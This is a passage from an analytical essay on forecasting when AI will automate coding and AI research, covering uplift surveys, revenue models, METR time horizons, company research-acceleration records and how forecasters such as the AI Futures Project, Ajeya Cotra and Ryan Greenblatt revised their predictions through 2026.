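The doubling time relies even more on staff surveys. Anthropic employees reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 with Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling 3.6 times, or once every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend, so the AI Futures Project corrected for that and estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who think uplift is growing more slowly.

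The two surveys also covered different groups of employees and used different averages. The 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from the other survey. Part of the apparent rise could reflect these differences.

The group argues that staff probably overestimate uplift, but that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the overestimate grew. This is right if staff always exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor. But small errors in the early figure can change the doubling time a lot, because uplift minus 1 was close to zero then. If the true uplift in September 2025 was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the doubling time is almost five months instead of 3.5.

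In later surveys, from October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. A forecaster who took 12 at face value as today's uplift and kept Kokotajlo's other assumptions would find less than one doubling left and expect an Automated Coder in four months. But Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers told METR they still used the models mainly as assistants, and that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller role. METR also says that staff put little effort into answering these informal Slack polls.

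Uplift may also stop growing exponentially. In the full model, growth speeds up as an Automated Coder gets closer, because AI takes over the last tasks that still need people. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, suggests that growth could instead slow if models become better programmers faster than they become trustworthy, because engineers would still have to check their work.

### Forecasting from revenue

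The AI Futures Project also uses the yearly revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, and the group's reasoning is that customers pay more for more capable models. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained/15)

The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it builds an Automated Coder, then calculates how many points models would have to gain for revenue to reach that level. If revenue had to grow 30-fold, for instance, models would have to gain 22 points, which would take about 18 months at 15 points a year.

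Linking revenue to capability instead of the calendar lets the forecast respond to changes in the pace of progress. The forecast date becomes later if companies build data centres more slowly, because models then gain fewer points a year, and earlier if AI speeds up research.

But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how a company divides its computing power between serving customers and training new models. A company could double its sales without a better model by shifting computing power from research to serving customers, which might delay its next model. A competitor's success could also lower the leader's revenue while AI as a whole keeps improving.

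Revenue can't grow tenfold a year for long either. At that rate, a company earning $100 billion a year would earn $10 trillion a year two years later, about a third of the US economy. The AI Futures Project expects growth to slow soon and uses 5- to 7-fold a year as its median for the current rate. At those rates, the 30-fold increase in the example would take 21 to 25 months. The revenue at which an Automated Coder would arrive is also a guess, with no past example to test it against.

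The group's three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views, and one of them had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift estimates. All three methods also use the same assumptions about how quickly computing power and algorithms will improve, so an error in those assumptions would move all the dates in the same direction.

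## Do gains on benchmarks predict gains in real work?

Most benchmarks consist of problems that software can check, because automatic scoring lets researchers test many models cheaply. Developers train reasoning models on the same kind of problem. A new class of model can therefore score far above the trend on benchmarks but improve much less at work that only people can judge, such as METR's judgement tasks.

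Results can also differ greatly between types of task. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models often misread what they see. In May 2025, when the best models could do hour-long tasks about half the time, Epoch AI asked why they had automated so little, given that most emails take less than an hour to write. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, that their goals can change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the work was done well.

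### Software that is cheap to check

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that easy checking helps a model in two ways. The developer can reward correct results during training. In use, the model can write its own tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat, so a mistake usually delays the project rather than ruining it. Greenblatt thinks the model's ability to check its own work matters more. In his view, a task that only the developer can easily check is not much better for a model than one that is hard for anybody to check.

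He estimates that by March 2026 public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is roughly 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected only 4 times. He gave models two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor. On a machine learning problem that depended more on good ideas, they made as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to just over a week.

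The benchmark WeirdML V2 fits this explanation. It showed no break from the trend when reasoning models arrived, and its limit of five attempts leaves models little room to test and fix their work.

Outsiders can't check the factor of 20, because Greenblatt estimated the human times himself and kept the two software projects secret. His argument is also a poor guide to timing. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been fairly good reasons to expect very fast progress that year, especially on easily checked programming, with horizons of perhaps 8 hours on METR's tasks by August. GPT-5's horizon that August was under two and a half hours, and the large gains on easily checked software came months later than his argument implied.

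Greenblatt doubts that these gains will speed up AI research by a similar factor. Most experiments at AI companies are expensive to check or need judgement to design and interpret, and he thinks models' judgement is improving much more slowly than their ability to work independently. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a direct test that gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data, and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

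### Objections to METR's tasks and human timings

METR's original tasks were all scored automatically, so they are the kind of work that suits reasoning models best. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin concludes that forecasters can learn almost nothing from the time horizon about whether AI will replace most office workers. He lists other ways the tasks differ from real work, most of which METR had acknowledged. Agents didn't have to deal with other agents, seldom had to use a limited resource sparingly, and could usually recover from a single mistake. On the messier half of the tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time.

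That chart covers only the models in METR's original study, so later models may do better. The study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reports that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the task set. If that continues, messiness would push back the forecast dates without changing the rate of improvement. However, few of METR's tasks were as messy as ordinary office work, so the study can't show whether models are improving at a similar rate on that work.

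Witkin also objects that models may have seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's data, have public solutions. METR's own results for Claude Opus 4.6 give this objection some support, since the model's time horizon was much shorter without the public tasks. *How to game the METR plot* adds that METR had only 14 tasks lasting a few hours, many of them cybersecurity and machine learning exercises of the kind that companies openly train for.

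Witkin's last criticism concerns the human timings. METR recruited mainly through its staff's professional contacts and ended up with about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It also paid by the hour, which rewards slow work and could make the horizons too long. But METR's bonuses, which Witkin describes, favor fast work. On a task with an average time of four hours, at $100 an hour, someone who succeeds in four hours earns $400 plus a $200 bonus for success. Someone who succeeds in three hours and is the fastest earns $300, the $200 bonus, and another $400 for speed, for a total of $900. Working an hour longer earns $100 but may forfeit $400, so only people with little chance of being fastest gain by going slowly.

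METR's contacts are probably faster than average engineers, which may also offset the effect of hourly pay. Three people per task is still very few. But an error common to all the timings wouldn't change the doubling time, so Witkin's criticism of the timings weakens claims such as "this model can do a day's work" more than it weakens the trend.

### What OpenAI and Google recorded

Company records are a better guide to real work than benchmarks, because nobody designed the tasks as a test. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) grew 2.9 times for the shorter tasks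 and 3.6 times for the longer ones.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two figures to add to those in OpenAI's own summary:

| Work given to agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
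| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a different breakdown, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Ease of checking only partly explains these differences. Agents did well at answering technical questions, even though a computer can't easily mark the answers. Code for serving models looks more like a benchmark problem, but it may need expensive tests on large systems, and Greenblatt would expect agents to struggle there. The kinds of work probably also differ in how long they take, which the table doesn't show.

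An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains the method. An AI agent classified researchers' sessions as successes or failures and estimated how long a person would have needed for each task, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. OpenAI left out any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It also left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which removes some of the work that is hardest to judge, so the success rate for all research work may be lower.

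The September edition reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The November figures cover tasks that agents completed on their own, and OpenAI had also updated its method, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the two as one series.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. If agents did only monitoring (79% success) and serving code (25%), increasing monitoring from 30% to 50% of the tasks would raise overall success from 41% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September data suggest such a shift, because agent use for monitoring and technical help grew especially fast between January and August. But researchers had also begun to delegate more demanding work, which would lower the success rate.

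Agents can be valuable even if they fail at most long tasks, because a researcher can discard a failed attempt. OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power in one question and 40% of its people in another. These answers are opinions about usefulness, and are weak evidence of how much faster the company's research moves with agents.

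Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's new flagship model, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but staff fully delegated only 11.9% of code changes to AI in September, up from 7.5% in April. Google's internal capability index had grown about 30% faster since April than before, a difference that chance could explain. A forecaster would infer much more automation from the share of code written by AI than from the share of code changes fully delegated to it.

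### Are horizons in real work 30 to 40 times shorter?

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses the two companies' records to argue that benchmark-based forecasts are far too optimistic. Naam calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He then estimated the task length that benchmarks imply for the same success rate, using a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. His estimates were almost nine hours for OpenAI and about six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the lengths he calculated from the records.

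Much of this gap could arise because the two sides measure task length differently. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project. A company's own researchers know their code and may work up to ten times as fast, as Naam acknowledges. Dividing by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1. In METR's own comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers, and dividing by that range leaves factors of about 2 to 8. Greenblatt had estimated the gap between METR's tasks and typical tasks inside AI companies at a factor of 2 or 3.

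The correction is valid only if the companies' estimates refer to their own experts. OpenAI describes its measure as the time "a human" would take. If its classifier estimated the time an ordinary engineer would take, different definitions explain much less of the gap.

Ambiguous requests and broken tools also shorten an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. Suppose that 10% of requests are impossible, whatever their length, and that on the others the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it was for o3. To succeed at 80% of all requests, agents would have to complete 89% of the possible ones. That cuts the measured 80% horizon by 55%, but the 50% horizon by only 23%. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, agents could never reach 80%, however short the task. METR removes tasks with confusing instructions, so its horizons largely avoid this problem. Naam raised OpenAI's figure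 to allow for impossible requests and says that the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions.

Researchers may also give agents harder tasks than METR does. A task that takes a specialist 20 minutes can require knowledge that no outsider has, and staff may do the easiest tasks themselves because explaining them takes longer than doing them. The size of this effect is unknown.

The benchmark side of the comparison is uncertain too. The longest 80% horizon on Naam's copy of METR's chart is Claude Mythos Preview's 4 hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The rest of the factor of 33 comes from extending the index rule to newer models. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the clearest acceleration.

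So the gap is probably real, but 33 and 41 look more like upper estimates than typical values.

### A delay or a slower trend?

If horizons in real work are always *k* times shorter than on benchmarks, and both double every *T* months, real work reaches each milestone later by

*T* × log₂ *k*

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap means a delay of 18 months, or 6 months after the tenfold correction for expertise. A constant gap therefore matters little for forecasts more than a year or two ahead.

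Benchmark gains become a worse guide to gains in real work if the gap between the two widens. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. But the trend predicts only about one doubling in those four months, and a moderate change in the mix of tasks could hide a doubling.

OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough check over seven months. The calculation below fits METR's logistic formula to each month's two success rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric mean of each range's endpoints). Success rose more on the longer tasks, so the October curve is flatter. The last two rows instead assume that the curve was equally steep in both months and that the difference in steepness is noise.

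| Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate curves | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80%, separate curves | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, equally steep curves | 37 minutes | 150 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 80%, equally steep curves | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

At 50% success, real work was keeping up with METR's benchmark or falling behind slowly. At 80%, the same four success rates are consistent with either no widening of the gap or almost no progress on real work. The 80% horizons are also sensitive to small changes in the data because they are much shorter than the tasks measured. If agents had completed only 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the separate curve would give a longer 80% horizon, 36 minutes instead of 16, despite the worse result.

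Naam's estimate is firmer than this one because he had monthly results for several task lengths. The changing task mix still affects his estimate, though, and impossible requests could hold the 80% horizon down however much the models improved. Greenblatt thought in early 2026 that the gap was not growing quickly, but he wrote before OpenAI had published any of these data. Google has published results by task length for only one period, so its data can't show a trend.

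Long forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Going from an 80% horizon of 16 minutes to one of a working month (167 hours) takes 9.3 doublings, which is less than three years at 3.6 months per doubling, almost four years at 5 months, and more than 14 years at 19 months. The 50% results favour one of the two shorter estimates. But 80% success is closer to what a company needs for work it wants to leave unsupervised, and the 80% records so far don't rule out the longest estimate.

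## How have forecasters revised their predictions, and how well did they do?

A few forecasters publish new predictions every few months and explain each change. Most of the events they predict haven't happened yet, so their revisions are often the best evidence of how well they handle new information. A forecaster who takes full account of the evidence shouldn't be able to guess which way the next revision will go. If the predicted dates keep moving in one direction, the forecaster is probably reacting too little each time, and if they swing back and forth, probably too much.

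### The AI Futures Project

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Most of its authors expected slower progress. Eli Lifland, one of them, explains in AXRP's *50* (2026) that the scenario's pace was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. By publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028. Other members of the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case, with about a one in five chance that events would move at least that fast.

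The two forecasters' medians have since moved as follows:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 | About 2030 | Superhuman AI Researcher |
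| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

An Automated Coder only has to replace a company's software engineers, and a superhuman coder is slightly stronger. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

The December 2025 dates came from a new forecasting model, so the method, the event and the evidence all changed at once. Lifland's median moved about two years later even though the new event was easier to achieve than the old one, so the delay was larger than the table suggests. A reader of the December post asked whether another year of data would narrow the forecast. AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that dates can also become less precise as they move later. Computing power and staff grow more slowly further into the future, which spreads the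 probability over more years.

The reasons for the April 2026 revision are easier to separate. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists new results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the switch to METR's new task collection, and a shorter doubling time for time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

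Much of this change didn't come from better models. When METR adopted new tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell by almost a fifth, mostly because it had measured old models again. The same proportional cut takes 5.5 months to 4.5, which equals Lifland's whole revision, though he also cited the new models' results. Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs to a third of its earlier length, which removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about six months, roughly a third of the shift in his date. A new model prompted this part of the revision, but nobody measured the horizon an Automated Coder needs.

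In August the group's dates barely moved, although it had changed its method considerably. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added forecasts based on uplift and revenue to those based on time horizons. They also allowed for the time a company needs to retrain its models with new algorithms, which makes very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely. Finally, they decided that their dates would now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Some of them had already been assuming this, although their published notes implied the opposite. Such a clarification can make a date earlier even if the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

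Lifland and colleagues felt somewhat more confident after these changes. Lifland still moved the model's dates later to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify, because the same adjustment had worked before. The original *AI 2027* model had predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but he had chosen 2030, and by August 2026 he thought his date looked more accurate. Brendan Halstead also thought unknown problems should push the date later, and lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Within three months, the group had found a large error in the opposite direction.

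### Comparing reality with a dated scenario

Kokotajlo also uses *AI 2027* to make forecasts. He compares the story's dated events with what has happened so far, estimates how fast reality is moving relative to the story, and rescales the remaining dates. If an event happens *m* months after the story's start, and reality moves at a fraction *p* of the story's pace, the event should really happen *m*/*p* months after the same start.

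An event that the story dates to January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen in March 2027 at 90% of the story's pace, in August 2027 at 75%, and in March 2028 at 60%. The group estimated the pace at about 65% in April 2026 and at 70 to 90% in August, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. At his preferred figure of 75%, Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder in mid-2027. He gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028, more than a year later.

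The 65% average combines measures that differ widely. Second Thoughts objects that it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. If uplift alone set the pace, the January 2027 event would not happen until 2035. A reply points out that the revenue of the leading AI companies has since overtaken the story's prediction. The group attributes part of the low uplift figure to a revised starting point, since it now thinks AI was helping programmers less in early 2025 than the story assumed.

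The rise from 65% in April to 70–90% in August is also hard to interpret, because the group had dropped some items, including the story's benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and its computing predictions for late 2025. Some of the story's events can't be scored by pace. For example, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026 in the story, and the group sees no sign that this has happened. By the group's comparison, though, Chinese models are about four months behind the best American ones, a smaller gap than the story's prediction of about six.

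Rescaling also assumes that reality will stay behind the forecast by the same proportion, which is doubtful for a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. If the speed-up depends on models reaching a certain level, a small delay in reaching it could grow into a large one, while an early speed-up could make up several months at once.

### The revision of November 2026

In November, the AI Futures Project thought it had found an early speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic.

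The group calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, roughly what METR's factor of 1.9 and the 80% share it attributed to AI imply. This is a large effect because AI that helps researchers find better algorithms doesn't directly increase training compute. If algorithms contribute just over half of the yearly gain in capability, as Ho and colleagues estimated, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.3 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

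*AI 2027* has a smaller effect at first. Its fictional company needs one week for algorithmic progress that would take a week and a half without AI, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press account of the revision. When the group reproduced the story's trend in its forecasting model, the overall pace reached 1.7 around April 2027. On this measure, real progress was about five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, the group had judged real progress to be 10 to 30% slower than the story's.

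The result was also a surprise by the group's own standards. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The researchers kept the model and its settings, but discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate. They also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
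|---|---|
| August model, only futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift as staff report it | Mid-2028 |

Because the model stayed the same, the first row isolates the effect of the new evidence better than any of the group's earlier revisions. But it doesn't account for uncertainty in the 1.7. 凤凰网 reports that METR's figure for the rise in scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the assumed difficulty of the benchmarks. The group acknowledges that the public evidence for the 1.7 is much weaker than for METR's 1.9.

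When a measurement is this uncertain and this far from expectations, the updating formula gives an estimate between the earlier view and the measurement. Suppose the earlier view centred on a speed-up of 1.3, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and the new figure of 1.7 is equally uncertain. The combined estimate is then 1.5. Keeping only simulated futures with a speed-up of 1.7 skips this step, so February 2027 is probably too early as a median. The date moved later when the researchers required the simulated futures to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

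The straight-line forecast is harder to dismiss, because it uses the faster pace without assuming that AI caused it or that it will increase further. Its weak point is the assumption that research judgement, meaning the ability to choose which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, improves in step with benchmark scores. Models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks, which gave little support for that assumption. Naam similarly rejects the group's recent forecasts because they extend benchmark trends that company records of real work don't match.

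Not everyone who accepted METR's findings revised their forecasts as much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, but thinks many others are only making changes they should have made months earlier. He notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its report on Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment. A forecaster who accepted that estimate in September would have found METR's figure of 1.7 much less surprising in November.

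### Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. In February, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low, and her new guess was over 100 hours.

She had started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she added a few hours in case progress had recently sped up. METR's January re-estimates, which came out after her forecast, show how much depended on that allowance. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, they give these horizons for 31 December 2026:

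| Trend used | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 (doubling every 196.5 days) | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 (130.8 days) | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 (88.6 days) | 124 hours |

Her median was close to the slowest trend, and both faster trends were above her 80th percentile of 40 hours. If her uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, she had given about a 1% chance to 100 hours or more. A month later, her new guess was 100 hours.

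Opus 4.6 changed her mind. She noted that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. She didn't rely on its exact horizon of about 12 hours. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run), which would have taken people weeks or months. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

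Later evidence suggests she was right to raise her forecast by more than two doublings, even though the updating formula would have changed it only slightly after one measurement this noisy. At METR's newest doubling time of 3.6 months, 12 hours in February becomes about 96 hours by the end of December. That estimate is at least as uncertain as the 12-hour measurement, but it supports her new forecast much better than her old one. Her January forecast was too low, so a small revision would have left most of the error in place.

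The question may never have a clear answer. Cotra expected METR to struggle to build tasks long enough to measure such horizons, and she doubts that the concept still works for projects that take weeks. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failed test, but a team can split a month-long project into parts. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Measured horizons would then rise sharply, and a forecast of 100 hours could also turn out far too low. The time a large team needs might then be a better measure of difficulty than the time one person needs.

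Her earlier work erred in the same direction. The comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quote a retrospective on her 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive. According to the retrospective, the model's assumptions about spending and the price of computing held up well, but it assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7 and 200% a year to a factor of 243, so this error outweighed the two accurate assumptions.

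In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt moved his forecast dates later when GPT-5 fell short of the very fast progress he had thought possible that year. In early 2026, he moved them earlier. According to *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of his post on easily checked software, he raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from 15% to about 30%. He had expected progress to slow in 2026 and now expected it to be faster than in 2025.

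Greenblatt's August revision was reasonable when he made it. A forecaster who gives real weight to very fast progress has to push the forecast later when that progress doesn't happen, even if the trend holds. But the revision left him expecting too little speedup from AI. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had predicted AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The low end of METR's range for Anthropic's overall acceleration, 1.3, would put AI's share at about 1.24, which is within his range, but the central estimate is far above it.

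Forecasters sometimes revise their predictions without new evidence. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecaster who appears to be Greenblatt first placed his forecast between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at his numbers more carefully, he moved it slightly later, close to Lifland's, and added that his views weren't very stable. A shift of a few months between two forecasts by the same person may therefore mean very little.

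### Larger groups

Surveys average out some of this instability. Epoch AI scored the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most participants had found the survey through the newsletter or posts of AI Digest, which ran it, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts for five benchmarks, and includes scores that OpenAI had announced for o3 before its release:

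| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI concluded that the group was right or close on everything except Cybench. But it first recorded an OSWorld score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error to about 13 points. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. Participants started from 24%, OpenAI's claimed score for the o3 preview, which the released model didn't match. This starting point was too high, but they also expected too little improvement, so the two errors cancelled out.

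Epoch AI suggests two causes for the 20-point miss on Cybench, based on the few dozen participants who explained their answers. Some called the benchmark hard without extending its trend, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores in cyberattack skills because these would attract scrutiny. But extending the trend would not have helped much. Pimpale and colleagues extended it carefully, and their forecast for the best harness was only four points above the survey's median.

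Participants made their largest error on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, and the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Applying the 3.4-fold growth they expected to the correct figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains some 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth.

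Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later, so accuracy on benchmarks didn't show who was right about the more distant future. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. Forecasting well one year also didn't guarantee doing so the next. Cotra came third in this survey, just before she made the forecast for 2026 that she withdrew within weeks.

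The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of experts and experienced forecasters. By May 2026, models had nearly reached the 80% time horizon that its median panellist did not expect until the end of the year. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the predicted date for "weakly general AI" moved further into the future between August 2025 and July 2026, while time horizons grew quickly.

A forecast date can move later without any bad news about progress. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, its median date stays equally far away, so it moves 11 months later after 11 months without the event. Only a longer delay would show that the forecasters had become more pessimistic. The same applies to Kokotajlo's and Lifland's later dates in December 2025, although Lifland's moved by much more than the eight months that had passed.

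### Over-reaction and under-reaction

Since mid-2024, Kokotajlo has moved his dates later twice and then earlier three times, ending back at 2027. Five revisions are too few to establish that he over-reacted in 2025, as the return to 2027 suggests, or that he under-reacted in 2026, as the three earlier dates in a row suggest. If each revision were equally likely to go in either direction, there would still be a 31% chance of the direction reversing at most once.

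The direction of the misses is more informative. Cotra, Greenblatt, the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel all underestimated progress in 2026, on measures ranging from time horizons to the speed of research. These misses share some causes, such as the growth in the time horizons METR measured and its assessment of Anthropic, so they aren't four independent failures. The forecasters' new agreement on earlier dates isn't independent either, because many of them revised after reading the same METR report.

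The survey results are even weaker evidence. Four of the five benchmark forecasts were too low, but an unbiased group would have a 19% chance of forecasting too low on at least four of the five if the errors were independent. The real chance is higher because a model that does well on one of these benchmarks tends to do well on the others.

A single result can count for more if a forecaster had considered it very unlikely. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the AI Futures Project's August model, under which a speed-up of 1.7 had at most a 4% chance, and 20% confident in a rival model that gave it a 30% chance. If the speed-up is real, confidence in the August model should fall to 35% or less. If METR overestimated AI's share, that confidence should fall by less or not at all.

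Whether a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 would be only weak evidence about which of the people who now disagree about it forecast better. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 60% chance and another 45%. The evidence would favour the first by 1.3 to 1 if it arrives, and the second by 1.4 to 1 if it doesn't.
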